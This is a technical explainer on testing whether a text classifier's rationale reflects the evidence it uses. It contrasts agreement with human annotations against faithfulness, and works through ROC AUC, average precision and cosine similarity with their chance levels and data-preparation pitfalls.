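# Testing whether a model uses the evidence in its rationale: agreement with human annotations, ROC, precision-recall and cosine scores, and unfamiliar data

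## The question: agreement with people and use by the model

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a customer review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was labeled negative. Developers therefore often show a rationale next to the prediction, which is the part of the text that supposedly led to it. A common check compares the rationale with the words that people picked out as evidence for the same label. This comparison is easy to run, but a close match does not show that the classifier used those words to make its prediction.

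An invented restaurant review, "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude," is labeled negative. An annotator asked to mark the words that support that label chooses "cold" and "rude". A classifier also predicts "negative", and the bottom row gives its scores for the nine words.

| | The | soup | was | cold | and | the | waiter | was | rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
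| Classifier's score | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The human rationale is the set of words (or, in a picture, regions) that annotators marked as evidence for a label, here "cold" and "rude". Each number in the bottom row is an attribution score, which is meant to show how much a token or pixel mattered to the prediction. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or part of one. The stated rationale is the evidence that a reader receives as the model's reason. Here the reader would take it from the highest scores, which belong to the same two words. Some models instead write their rationale in sentences.

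Many methods produce attribution scores. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes one that measures how sharply the prediction responds to a tiny change in the numbers representing a token, and another that sets those numbers to zero and measures how far the prediction moves. The scores in the table could also be attention weights. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks in which the representation of each token repeatedly takes in information from the other tokens. An attention weight is the share of attention that a token receives at one point in this process. The shares at each point add up to 1, as the scores in the table do. Researchers often use attention weights as attribution scores, partly because the model already computes them.

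### Where the human marks come from

The practice of asking annotators for such marks goes back to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). The researchers wanted to train classifiers on fewer examples, not to check a model's explanations. Annotators read film reviews and highlighted words and phrases that indicated someone should see the film or avoid it. They were told that they need not mark everything. The researchers then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copies. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

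One of their side results helps interpret a mismatch between people and models. Deleting the marked phrases from the training reviews hurt the classifier, as expected, but deleting all the other text hurt it more. Some of the larger loss may come from training on fragments and then testing on whole reviews. Even so, the unmarked text seems to have held useful evidence, so a classifier's use of unmarked words is not necessarily an error.

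Later researchers have collected marks for other kinds of text. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *YELP-HAT Dataset* covers 5,000 restaurant reviews, with three annotators for each. They first chose a sentiment and then highlighted the words that indicated it.

Rationale training, which papers call explanation or attention regularisation, continues the idea of teaching with marks. As the model learns the labels, training also penalises it whenever its attribution scores differ from the human rationale. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, apply this penalty to the attention weights of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Researchers hope the model will then rely more on the cues that people use and less on accidental ones.

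### Two questions that look like one

In the soup review, agreement is how closely the scores match the human marks. The area under the ROC curve, the area under the precision-recall curve and cosine similarity all measure it. The model uses the marked words if its prediction depends on them. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing "cold" and "rude" and running the classifier again. The agreement measures are computed only from the marks and the scores, so they would give the same result if the same scores came from a different model or from no model.

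Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many papers blurred this distinction, and argued for separating an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the prediction. Agreement, meaning similarity to human explanations, is narrower than plausibility. In their survey, *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that authors also use "plausibility" to mean persuasiveness or usefulness.

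Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation or human-supplied labels, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

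That objection seems right against reading an agreement score as a measure of faithfulness. It is weaker against an experiment that uses the human marks only to choose which words to remove, because the result then depends on how the model responds. Still, such experiments have not settled how to test faithfulness in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes this as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

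### Four combinations

Suppose that unhappy diners in the training reviews tend to mention the waiter, while happy ones write about the food. A classifier can then do well by treating "waiter" as a sign of a negative review. Such a feature is a shortcut, because it correlates with the label in the training data without being a reason for it. Papers usually call this a spurious correlation. The soup review now has four possibilities.

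| | Prediction depends on "cold" and "rude" | Prediction depends on "waiter" |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on "cold" and "rude" | Agreement and use | Agreement without use |
| Highest scores on other words | Use without agreement | Neither agreement nor use |

In the simplest case, the classifier relies on "cold" and "rude", and its highest scores are on those words. Changing the review to "The soup was hot and the waiter was kind" turns the prediction positive.

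A model can score just as well on agreement with people when it doesn't use the evidence in its rationale. In this example, the scores are identical to those in the first table, but the model bases its prediction on the word "waiter". Changing the review to say that the soup was hot and the waiter kind leaves the prediction negative, whereas replacing "waiter" with "host" makes it positive. Anyone who relied on the scores would wrongly conclude that the complaints drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes such an explanation for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

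If the classifier relies on "waiter" and also gives "waiter" its highest score, agreement is low and the classifier doesn't use the marked words. The explanation is still correct, and it is useful because it exposes the shortcut. A developer who kept only models with high agreement would discard this model and keep the one with the same shortcut but higher agreement. In *REFER*, a paper on training models to give rationales, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) draw the same contrast between rationales that reflect a model's inner process but make no sense to people and convincing rationales that play no part in its decision.

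Use without agreement is perhaps the least intuitive combination. The prediction depends on "cold" and "rude", and flips when someone changes them, but the scores are highest for "was" and "and". This can happen with attention weights because, in a transformer's later layers, the representation of "was" already includes information from its neighbour "cold", so a high weight on "was" may draw on that information too.

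If the scores were faithful, the two mixed cases could not occur. A high score on any word, whether "cold", "rude" or "waiter", would mean that the prediction depends on that word. Agreement is therefore evidence of use only to the degree that the scores are faithful, and comparing them with human marks cannot establish that they are.

Actual classifiers are less clear-cut than these four. A prediction can rest partly on "rude" and partly on "waiter". Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness, too, as a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and always loses some information. A classifier can also behave differently from one review to the next. Zhou and colleagues show that a single example is weak evidence for a general rule, such as that a model gives strongly positive words a high weight and ignores stop words (small function words). They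 use SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it. In one film review, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02, which fits that rule. Over the data as a whole, however, words more positive than "memorable" reached 0.48 only 3.1% of the time, and more than a third of stop words had scores too large to neglect.

### Unfamiliar data

Unfamiliar data, also called out-of-distribution or out-of-domain data, are inputs from a different source or domain than the training data. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews might have to label restaurant reviews. The task is still to tell praise from complaint, and words such as "wonderful" and "awful" indicate the same sentiment in both domains. In *BERT, but Better*, a master's thesis that compares film, restaurant and beer reviews, Pieke (2023) distinguishes a change in the inputs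 from a change in how the inputs relate to their labels. Mentions of cold soup, which seldom appear in film reviews, are an example of the first. The word "cheesy" is an example of the second, because it is a complaint about dialogue but often praise for a pizza.

Shortcuts are especially likely to fail when a classifier moves to unfamiliar data. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) contrasts the genuine cue "wonderful" with "Spielberg", a name that may be associated with positive film reviews but doesn't indicate whether the writer liked the film. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, by Chew, Lin and colleagues, gives "performances" as another word that a classifier may wrongly learn as a positive sign. Both words are presumably rare in restaurant reviews, so a classifier that relied on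 them would lose its cue there.

Stop words may do more damage because they appear everywhere. Pieke reports that Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, found that a BERT model's accuracy fell substantially between film reviews and tweets. They attributed the drop to the model having learned that words like "and", "or" and "but" appeared in different proportions in positive and negative film reviews.

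An ordinary test doesn't reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews and contain the same shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues showed this in their 2026 experiments by planting a shortcut in a set of 500 film reviews. They altered the punctuation in half of the reviews, so that positive ones had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. BERT, without rationale training, then had an F1 score of 1.00 on test reviews with the same punctuation pattern. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false labels.) It scored 0.83 on unaltered reviews and 0.00 on reviews with the two punctuation marks swapped. The swap is harsher than most real changes of domain, in which a shortcut is more likely to fade than to reverse.

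The difference between agreement and use matters more on unfamiliar data. Suppose two classifiers are both accurate on film reviews and both give their highest scores to words like "wonderful", but one depends on those words and the other depends on directors' names. Accuracy and agreement can't distinguish them on film reviews. On restaurant reviews, the classifier that depends on "wonderful" will probably keep much of its accuracy, while the other will have little evidence to use because few of those reviews name directors.

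Labelled restaurant reviews would quickly reveal the difference, but people often apply a classifier to new text because they have no labels for it. They may turn to attribution scores instead, since these need no labels. However, *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) noted that researchers had evaluated explanation methods mostly on data from the same distribution as the training data, where a hidden shortcut still works.

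## Preparing the human marks and the model's scores

An agreement score compares two lists of numbers, one from people and one from a model. For the soup review, both lists were complete, with one number per word. With real data, researchers have to build the lists themselves, and their choices can move the result from worse than chance to better than chance even if the model doesn't change.

### The human marks

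The words annotators mark depend partly on their instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, paid online workers to mark the important words in 100 film-review sentences and 100 common-sense questions, and varied the wording of the task. Most versions used vague wording, such as words that "support" the sentiment. In one version, workers had to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the answer. These workers marked the fewest words and the smallest share of stop words. Workers marked longer stretches when their sample answers highlighted whole phrases than when the samples highlighted single words. A model whose scores concentrate on single words will presumably agree better with sparse marks, and Chiang and Lee found that some explanation methods score better against marks from particular instructions.

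The choice of workers matters too. Among workers with an approval rating above 80% on the site, about 17% of the annotations for the questions contained no marks, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject such answers. Among workers rated above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%, but workers at every rating level gave some careless answers, such as marking only the first word. Such marks bring every model's agreement closer to chance.

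Careful annotators can still differ in how much they mark. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, calls marks sufficient if they justify the label and comprehensive if they include all the evidence for it. Zaidan and colleagues had told the annotators of their film reviews that they need not mark everything, so DeYoung and colleagues collected comprehensive marks for some of the reviews. Incomplete marks can make a good model look worse. If a review calls a film dull at the start and tedious at the end, and the annotator marked only "dull", a high score on "tedious" counts as a mistake.

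Some "human" marks come only indirectly from people. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) used an automatic rule to derive word marks for a set of film-review sentences. For 50 reviews of businesses on the website Yelp, they gave the language model Llama 3 five hand-marked examples, had it generate marks, and then corrected the results. Correction should remove clear errors, but the unchanged marks still come from a language model.

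When several people mark the same text, someone has to combine their marks. Pieke averaged them for the restaurant reviews. In the thesis's example, three annotators mark "This food is good", and the averages for the four words are 0.33, 0.67, 0.33 and 1. Cosine similarity can use these averages directly, but ROC AUC, the area under the ROC curve, needs yes-or-no marks. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen marked token above a randomly chosen unmarked one. If a word counts as marked when most annotators chose it, the marked words are "food" and "good". If one annotator is enough, all four words are marked, and ROC AUC is undefined because there are no unmarked words.

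ROC AUC is also undefined for a text with no marks. So is cosine similarity, because a list of zeros has no direction. Pieke dropped such texts, which made up 5.3% of the film reviews, 0.4% of the restaurant reviews and 10.2% of the beer reviews. The loss was much greater in a dataset about emotions, where between 37 and 58 of the 100 test texts had no marks, depending on the emotion. Dropping these texts means that the average score describes only texts in which people found something to mark. Chiang and Lee avoided the problem by requiring at least one mark per text, but this forces annotators to mark a word even when none stands out.

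### Majority marks and graded marks

A majority vote discards disagreement between annotators that an average would keep. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects hate speech detection, where people often choose the same label for different reasons. They used about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each and 7,000 Portuguese comments with two. They built several versions of the marks from the same annotations, including the majority's choice, every word that anyone chose, a random sample of words, and graded marks that average the annotators' choices. They trained BERT models on each version and used attention weights as attribution scores.

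The table shows their results for a method that trains the model's attention to match the human marks. Token F1 compares the model's top words with yes-or-no marks, and the area under the precision-recall curve compares the model's scores with graded marks. The two rows with graded marks use different formulas for the training penalty.

| Marks used in training | English, token F1 | English, precision-recall area | Portuguese, token F1 | Portuguese, precision-recall area |
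|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Any annotator | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random sample | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Graded, soft cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that their measures generally favour softer marks, but these figures only partly support that. The best graded model scores higher than the majority version in English but lower in Portuguese, and switching the penalty formula changes the precision-recall area more than switching from majority to graded marks does. Each figure also comes from a single random seed, so the small gaps may be noise. Puzzlingly, the random sample did almost as well as the majority's marks on token F1 in English. That would be alarming if the sample came from the whole post rather than only from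 words that annotators had chosen, but Muscato and colleagues don't specify which.

They also checked whether the two kinds of scoring rank models similarly. Over roughly ten configurations, the correlation between token F1 and the precision-recall area was 0.50 in English and 0.65 in Portuguese. So the model that scores best against majority marks may not score best against graded ones, although some of the difference must come from the measures. The precision-recall area normally requires yes-or-no marks, and the paper gives no formula for the graded version.

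### The model's scores

BERT adds a classification token to the start of every text and bases its prediction on that token's final representation. The simplest attribution score is the attention that this token pays to each of the others in the last layer. Every token has a vector called a key, and the classification token has another called a query. The attention weight of token *i* is

a_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d),

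where q is the query, k_i is the key of token *i*, d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and researchers often average the heads.

By the final layer, each token's representation already contains information from other tokens, which that layer's attention weights alone don't trace. Attention rollout is meant to trace that information back to the words. For each layer, it averages the table of attention weights between all pairs of tokens with a table in which every token attends only to itself. This accounts for the residual connection, through which a token keeps its earlier representation. Rollout then multiplies the averaged tables from all layers.

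A two-layer example shows the effect. In the first layer, "was" gives 0.8 of its attention to "cold" and 0.2 to itself, while "cold" and the classification token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.6 to "was", 0.2 to "cold" and 0.2 to itself, so final-layer attention ranks "was" well above "cold". In rollout, the classification token's second-layer weights become 0.3 for "was" and 0.1 for "cold", and the first-layer weights for "was" become 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for "cold". The score for "was" is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the score for "cold" is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22, so rollout ranks "cold" above "was".

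Input-times-gradient uses the model's output rather than its attention weights. It multiplies each number representing a token by that number's gradient, which is the rate at which the output for a label changes as the number changes. It then combines the products for each token into one score, for example by adding them up. In a model that only multiplied its inputs by fixed weights and added the results, each product would be that input's exact contribution. In a neural network it is an approximation, because the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

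ALTI and DecompX break down the network's internal computation. A large attention weight can be misleading if the vector it multiplies is small, so ALTI accounts for the vectors. It splits the output of each layer's attention block into one part per input token, scores each part by how close it is to the whole output, and combines the scores across layers much as rollout does. It leaves out the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately after the attention step. DecompX includes them and carries the separate parts forward from layer to layer. One version continues through the final classifier, so its scores show whether a token counted for or against the label.

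Ferreira and colleagues trained models without human rationales, applied all of these methods to those same models, and compared the scores with the same human marks on short film-review sentences. They averaged the results over 15 training runs.

| Method | What it covers | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer attention | Attention weights in one layer | 0.356 |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights in all layers | 0.279 |
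| Input-times-gradient | Whole model, through its gradients | 0.507 |
| ALTI | Attention blocks in all layers | 0.590 |
| DecompX | All layers | 0.575 |
| DecompX with classifier | All layers and the classifier | 0.585 |

Random scores would give about 0.5. A researcher who used rollout would conclude that these models tend to rank the marked words below the rest, while one who used ALTI would report mild agreement. No method consistently gives higher scores than the others, either. On full-length film reviews, final-layer attention reached 0.700, compared with 0.581 for input-times-gradient and 0.496 for rollout. ALTI and DecompX have no results on these reviews because they took too long or ran out of memory on long texts.

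Ferreira and colleagues also tested how well each method describes the model by removing or keeping the highest-scoring words and measuring the effect on the predictions. ALTI and DecompX did best in those tests, which is a reason to prefer them where the texts are short enough, regardless of how well their scores agree with the human marks.

### Matching the two lists

Models score tokens, and BERT's tokens are sometimes only pieces of the words that people mark. Pieke gave each piece the mark of the whole word. In the thesis's made-up example, "restaurant" becomes "rest", "au" and "rant", so a mark on that word would count three times. The alternative is to combine the pieces' scores into one score per word, but the ranking of words can then depend on how the scores are combined. If each piece of "restaurant" scores 0.1 and "rude" scores 0.2, "restaurant" ranks higher when the pieces' scores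 are added, and "rude" ranks higher when they are averaged.

The classification token and the separator token that ends the text have no human marks, because annotators never see them. Pieke, following earlier work, set both to 1. Keeping them in the comparison can hide a complete mismatch. Suppose a classifier ranks the marked words in the soup review, "cold" and "rude", below the other seven, giving a ROC AUC of 0. If the two special tokens count as marked and have the highest scores, they rank above all seven unmarked words, and the ROC AUC rises to 0.5. Leaving special tokens out of both lists seems better when the question is about words.

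BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so Pieke kept the beginning of each film review and cut the rest. DeYoung and colleagues counted an average of 774 tokens in these reviews. This discards any human marks after the cut, and a review whose verdict comes at the end may lose most of its evidence. Ferreira and colleagues used a model that let them keep up to 1,024 tokens.

Averaging over attention heads can hide a high weight from a single head. If one of 12 heads gives "cold" a weight of 0.6 and the other 11 give it 0.01 each, the average is about 0.06. Muscato and colleagues used a single head in a single layer. They tried the classification token's attention and the average attention from all tokens, and found that the average worked better in English while the classification token worked better in Portuguese. Researchers who select a head or variant because it agrees well with people should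 select it on different texts from those they report results on, or the reported agreement will be too high.

How to treat signed scores depends on what the annotators marked. In a negative review that praises the dessert, "delicious" may have a score of −0.4 because it counts against the label. If annotators marked only evidence for the label, the sign should stay so that "delicious" ranks low. Taking absolute values would move it near the top, which could be right if annotators marked every opinion, as one did in a restaurant review that Pieke shows. The emotion dataset also has signed human marks, with +1 for a cue that supports an emotion and −1 for a cue against it. If one annotator gives a word +1 and another gives it −1, the average is 0, the same as for a word nobody marked.

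### Images

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan represent the human rationale for an image as a grid with 1 for each pixel inside the marked region and 0 for each pixel outside (*Explanation Alignment*, MIT). They rarely needed new annotations. They used existing boxes around the object for photographs of objects, built a region from recorded mouth positions for smiling faces, and took the bright pixels for handwritten digits.

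The model's scores form a saliency map, which has a score for every pixel and often for each of its three colour values. Bang and colleagues add up the scores for the colour values to get one score per pixel and keep the pixels above a threshold. They then calculate intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the model's region and the human region divided by the number in at least one of them. A second measure, the Pointing Game, checks only whether the single highest-scoring point lies in the human region. If the human region has 100 pixels and the model's region consists of 50 of them, intersection over union is 0.5, while the Pointing Game gives the full score. The final score is the average over all images.

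In one experiment they added a coloured square to the corner of each digit image and trained a model on data in which the colour indicated the digit. The model was 99.6% accurate on similar images, but its most salient point lay on the digit only 4.8% of the time, against 69.9% for a model trained with random colours. The low score did flag a shortcut, but the evidence that the model used the square comes from an intervention in which randomising the colours reduced its accuracy to 46.1%.

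The region an annotator marks can determine the result. Bang and colleagues trained three smile detectors with accuracies of 92% to 93%. The most salient point was on the mouth in 84% of images for one model, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which focused more on the nose. All three scored above 99% when the region covered the skin of the face. An annotator who thinks people recognise a smile by the mouth would therefore reject a model that another annotator would accept.

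The choice of saliency method affects scores for images as much as the choice of attribution method does for text. When Bang and colleagues applied plain gradients to 195 models that classify photographs, intersection over union ranged from 0 to 0.2. When they applied Grad-CAM, which produces smoother maps, to 150 of those models, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Plain gradients also gave transformers lower scores than convolutional networks, an older design, partly because transformers process images in square patches, which show up in the maps. Bang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores across saliency methods or across these two kinds of network. The choice between intersection over union and the Pointing Game made less difference, as the two ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

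## Computing the three agreement scores

ROC AUC, average precision and cosine similarity each summarize how well a model's scores match the human marks in a single number, but they can rank two models differently. To illustrate this, the table lists the attention weights that two models give to the ten tokens of an invented text, from highest to lowest. The two human-marked tokens are in bold.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
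|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.60** | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | **0.01** |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.18 | **0.12** | **0.11** | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Model A gives one marked token more attention than all the other tokens combined, and gives the other marked token the least. Model B ranks both marked tokens fairly high, behind two unmarked ones.

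In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens and m is the number that annotators marked. The prevalence, p = m/n, is 0.2 here. Token i has the score s_i and the human mark h_i, which is 1 if an annotator marked the token and 0 otherwise.

### ROC AUC

To find the chance that a marked token outscores an unmarked one, compare every marked token with every unmarked token, count a tie as half a win, and divide by the number of pairs:

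ROC AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (m × (n − m)).

Two marked and eight unmarked tokens form 16 pairs of one marked and one unmarked token. In model A, the marked token with a score of 0.60 scores higher than all eight unmarked tokens, and the one with 0.01 scores lower than all eight, so the ROC AUC is 8/16 = 0.50. In model B, each marked token scores higher than six of the eight unmarked tokens, so the ROC AUC is 12/16 = 0.75.

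The name comes from the receiver operating characteristic curve. As a threshold is lowered from the highest score to the lowest, every token that scores at or above it is selected. The curve plots the fraction of marked tokens selected (the true positive rate) against the fraction of unmarked tokens selected (the false positive rate). For model B, a threshold of 0.18 selects two of the eight unmarked tokens and no marked ones, so the curve runs along the bottom to 0.25. By a threshold of 0.11 it has risen straight up to 1, where it stays for the remaining 0.75 of the width. The area under it is 0.75, the same as the fraction of pairs won. Model A's curve rises to 0.5 at once and stays there until the threshold has passed every unmarked token, so its area is 0.50.

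*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes both views for images. It covers models that predict where people look, and the marked pixels are those where someone's eyes rested. ROC AUC then measures how well a model can pick which of two locations people looked at. Because an image has so many pixels, one version compares the marked pixels with a random sample of the image's pixels instead of with all the rest.

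### Average precision

Precision is the fraction of selected tokens that are marked, and recall is the fraction of marked tokens that the threshold has selected. Plotting precision against recall as the threshold falls gives the precision-recall curve. Average precision summarises the curve by weighting the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall since the previous one:

AP = Σ_t (R_t − R_{t−1}) × P_t,

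where P_t and R_t are the precision and recall at the t-th threshold and R_0 is 0. Recall increases only when the threshold reaches a marked token. If no marked token ties with another token, average precision is therefore the mean of the precisions at the marked tokens' ranks:

AP = (1/m) × Σ_k k / r_k,

where r_k is the rank of the k-th marked token, counting from the top.

Model A's marked tokens have ranks 1 and 10. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/10 at the second, so average precision is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60. Model B's marked tokens have ranks 3 and 4, which gives (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42, so Model A now ranks above Model B.

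### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per token and measures the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cosine = Σ_i s_i h_i / (√(Σ_i s_i²) × √(Σ_i h_i²)).

With yes-or-no marks, the numerator is the total score of the marked tokens, and the second square root is √m. In model A, the marked tokens' scores add up to 0.61. The squares of all ten scores add up to 0.3820, whose square root is 0.618. The cosine is 0.61/(0.618 × 1.414) = 0.70. In model B, the marked tokens' scores add up to 0.23, and the squares of all ten scores to 0.1248, whose square root is 0.353. The cosine is 0.23/(0.353 × 1.414) = 0.46.

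Attention weights are never negative, so their cosine with the marks lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if all the marked tokens have equal scores and every other token has a score of 0. Methods that produce signed scores can give a negative cosine.

Model A scores higher on average precision and cosine similarity, while model B scores higher on ROC AUC. The rankings differ because ROC AUC counts all pairs equally, average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and cosine similarity depends on the size of the scores.

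### Chance levels

These numbers mean little without the value an uninformative model would get. One such model is uniform attention, which gives each of the ten tokens a weight of 0.1. Another randomly shuffles a real model's scores among the tokens. The table compares both with models A and B. The shuffled rows are averages over all possible placements.

| | ROC AUC | Average precision | Cosine similarity |
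|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Uniform attention | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Model A's scores, shuffled | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Model B's scores, shuffled | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Chance ROC AUC is 0.5, whatever fraction of tokens is marked. If the scores are unrelated to the marks, a marked token is as likely to score below an unmarked one as above it. Under uniform attention, all 16 comparisons are ties, and each counts as half a point.

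The usual chance level for average precision is the prevalence. Uniform attention gets exactly this value because all ten tokens tie, so a single threshold selects them all. Recall goes from 0 to 1 in one step, and precision at that step is 2/10. Random scores give nearly the same result when the list is long. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding smooth transitions between film shots, includes a simulation with 10,000 items in which average precision was 0.2 for a prevalence of 0.2 and 0.8 for a prevalence of 0.8.

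For short lists, the prevalence underestimates the average precision expected from a random ranking. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, worked through a list of five documents, two of them relevant. The mean average precision over the ten possible rankings is 0.593, although the prevalence is 0.40. The mean is higher because average precision uses only the precisions at the relevant items. A relevant item ranked first contributes a precision of 1, and in a short list this happens often enough by chance to raise the mean.

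Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derived a formula for the expected value. If the ranking covers the whole list, it simplifies to

expected AP = (m − 1)/(n − 1) + H_n × (n − m)/(n(n − 1)),

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For ten tokens with two marked, H_n is 2.929 and the expected value is 0.111 + 0.260 = 0.37. Model B's 0.42 is more than double what uniform attention gets, but only slightly better than a random order. Of the 45 ways to place two marked tokens in ten ranks, 14 score at least as high as model B. A single short text therefore says very little, and even an average over many short texts needs the exact chance level. Bestgen found that the gap between the exact value and the prevalence falls below 0.01 once the list has 600 items, so for a full-length film review the prevalence is good enough.

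Chance levels differ so much between datasets that a higher precision-recall area can indicate worse agreement. DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the seven datasets in their benchmark and compared its attention weights with random scores. The table shows the precision-recall areas for both, along with the average text length and the share of the text that annotators marked in the training data.

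| Dataset | Tokens per text | Share marked | Area, random scores | Area, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 4,761 | 1.3% | 0.014 | 0.506 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.074 | 0.525 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 17.4% | 0.186 | 0.244 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 327 | 20.0% | 0.244 | 0.235 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 9.4% | 0.259 | 0.417 |
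| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16 | 27.3% | 0.357 | 0.395 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 26.6% | 0.594 | 0.606 |

Attention has its highest area, 0.606, on the common-sense questions, where random scores do almost as well. Its area on the medical trials is 0.506, about 36 times the chance level.

The table also shows that prevalence can be a poor estimate of the chance score. For e-SNLI, the exact formula with 16 tokens and 4 marked gives 0.37, close to the measured 0.357. On film reviews, random scores do much better than the 9.4% of marked tokens would suggest, probably because the test reviews have the more complete marks that DeYoung and colleagues collected later. Those marks covered 19.1% of tokens in a sample of 50 reviews. The 0.594 for CoS-E is too high for either explanation, and the paper gives no other. Running random scores through the same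 code on the same test texts is safer than relying on a formula alone.

Cosine similarity has a chance level that is easy to overlook. Suppose that every token has the same score c. The marked tokens' scores then add up to mc, the square root of the summed squares of the scores is c√n, and the square root for the marks is √m. Therefore

cosine = mc / (c√n × √m) = √(m/n) = √p.

At a prevalence of 0.2, uniform attention gets a cosine score of 0.45, so model B's 0.46 is barely above what it would get by ignoring the text. This baseline rises with prevalence, from 0.22 if people marked 5% of the tokens to 0.71 if they marked half.

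Shuffling uneven scores gives a lower chance level than uniform attention does. After shuffling, the marked tokens receive on average a fraction p of the total score, so the expected cosine is √p multiplied by the mean score and divided by the root mean square of the scores. The ratio of the mean to the root mean square is 1 for uniform attention and smaller for uneven attention. For model A, whose attention sits mostly on one token, the shuffled scores have an average cosine of 0.23, far below its actual cosine of 0.70. For model B, the shuffled average is 0.40. It seems sensible to compare a cosine with both levels, because the uniform level tests whether the model does better than spreading its attention evenly, and the shuffled level tests whether its large scores are on the right tokens.

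### Averaging over texts or pooling tokens

To get one score for a whole dataset, you can either compute the score for each text and average the results, or pool the tokens from all the texts into one list and compute the score once. Software often offers both. For example, the ferret library, which evaluates explanations of text classifiers, can average token F1 (described below) over texts or compute it from pooled counts. Its precision-recall function handles one text at a time.

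Pooling tokens across texts can distort the ROC AUC of attention weights. The weights add up to 1 in every text, so tokens in short texts typically have higher weights than tokens in long ones. For example, a dataset might have one text of 10 tokens with 2 marked and one of 100 tokens with 5 marked. If a model gives uniform attention to both, each token gets 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second. Computed per text, the ROC AUC is 0.50 both times, as it should be for uniform weights. After pooling, there are 7 marked and 103 unmarked tokens, which make 721 pairs. The marked token has the higher weight in 190 pairs, the same weight in 491 and the lower weight in 40, so the ROC AUC is (190 + 491/2)/721 = 0.60. The pooled score is above 0.50 only because the shorter text has a higher share of marked tokens.

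Pooling can also lower a good model's score. Marked tokens in a long text may have the highest weights in that text, at 0.05 each, but still rank below unmarked tokens with 0.08 in a short text. Averaging per text avoids both errors because it only compares tokens within the same text, where they share the same total attention. It also gives a ten-word review as much influence as a thousand-word one, whereas long texts dominate a pooled score.

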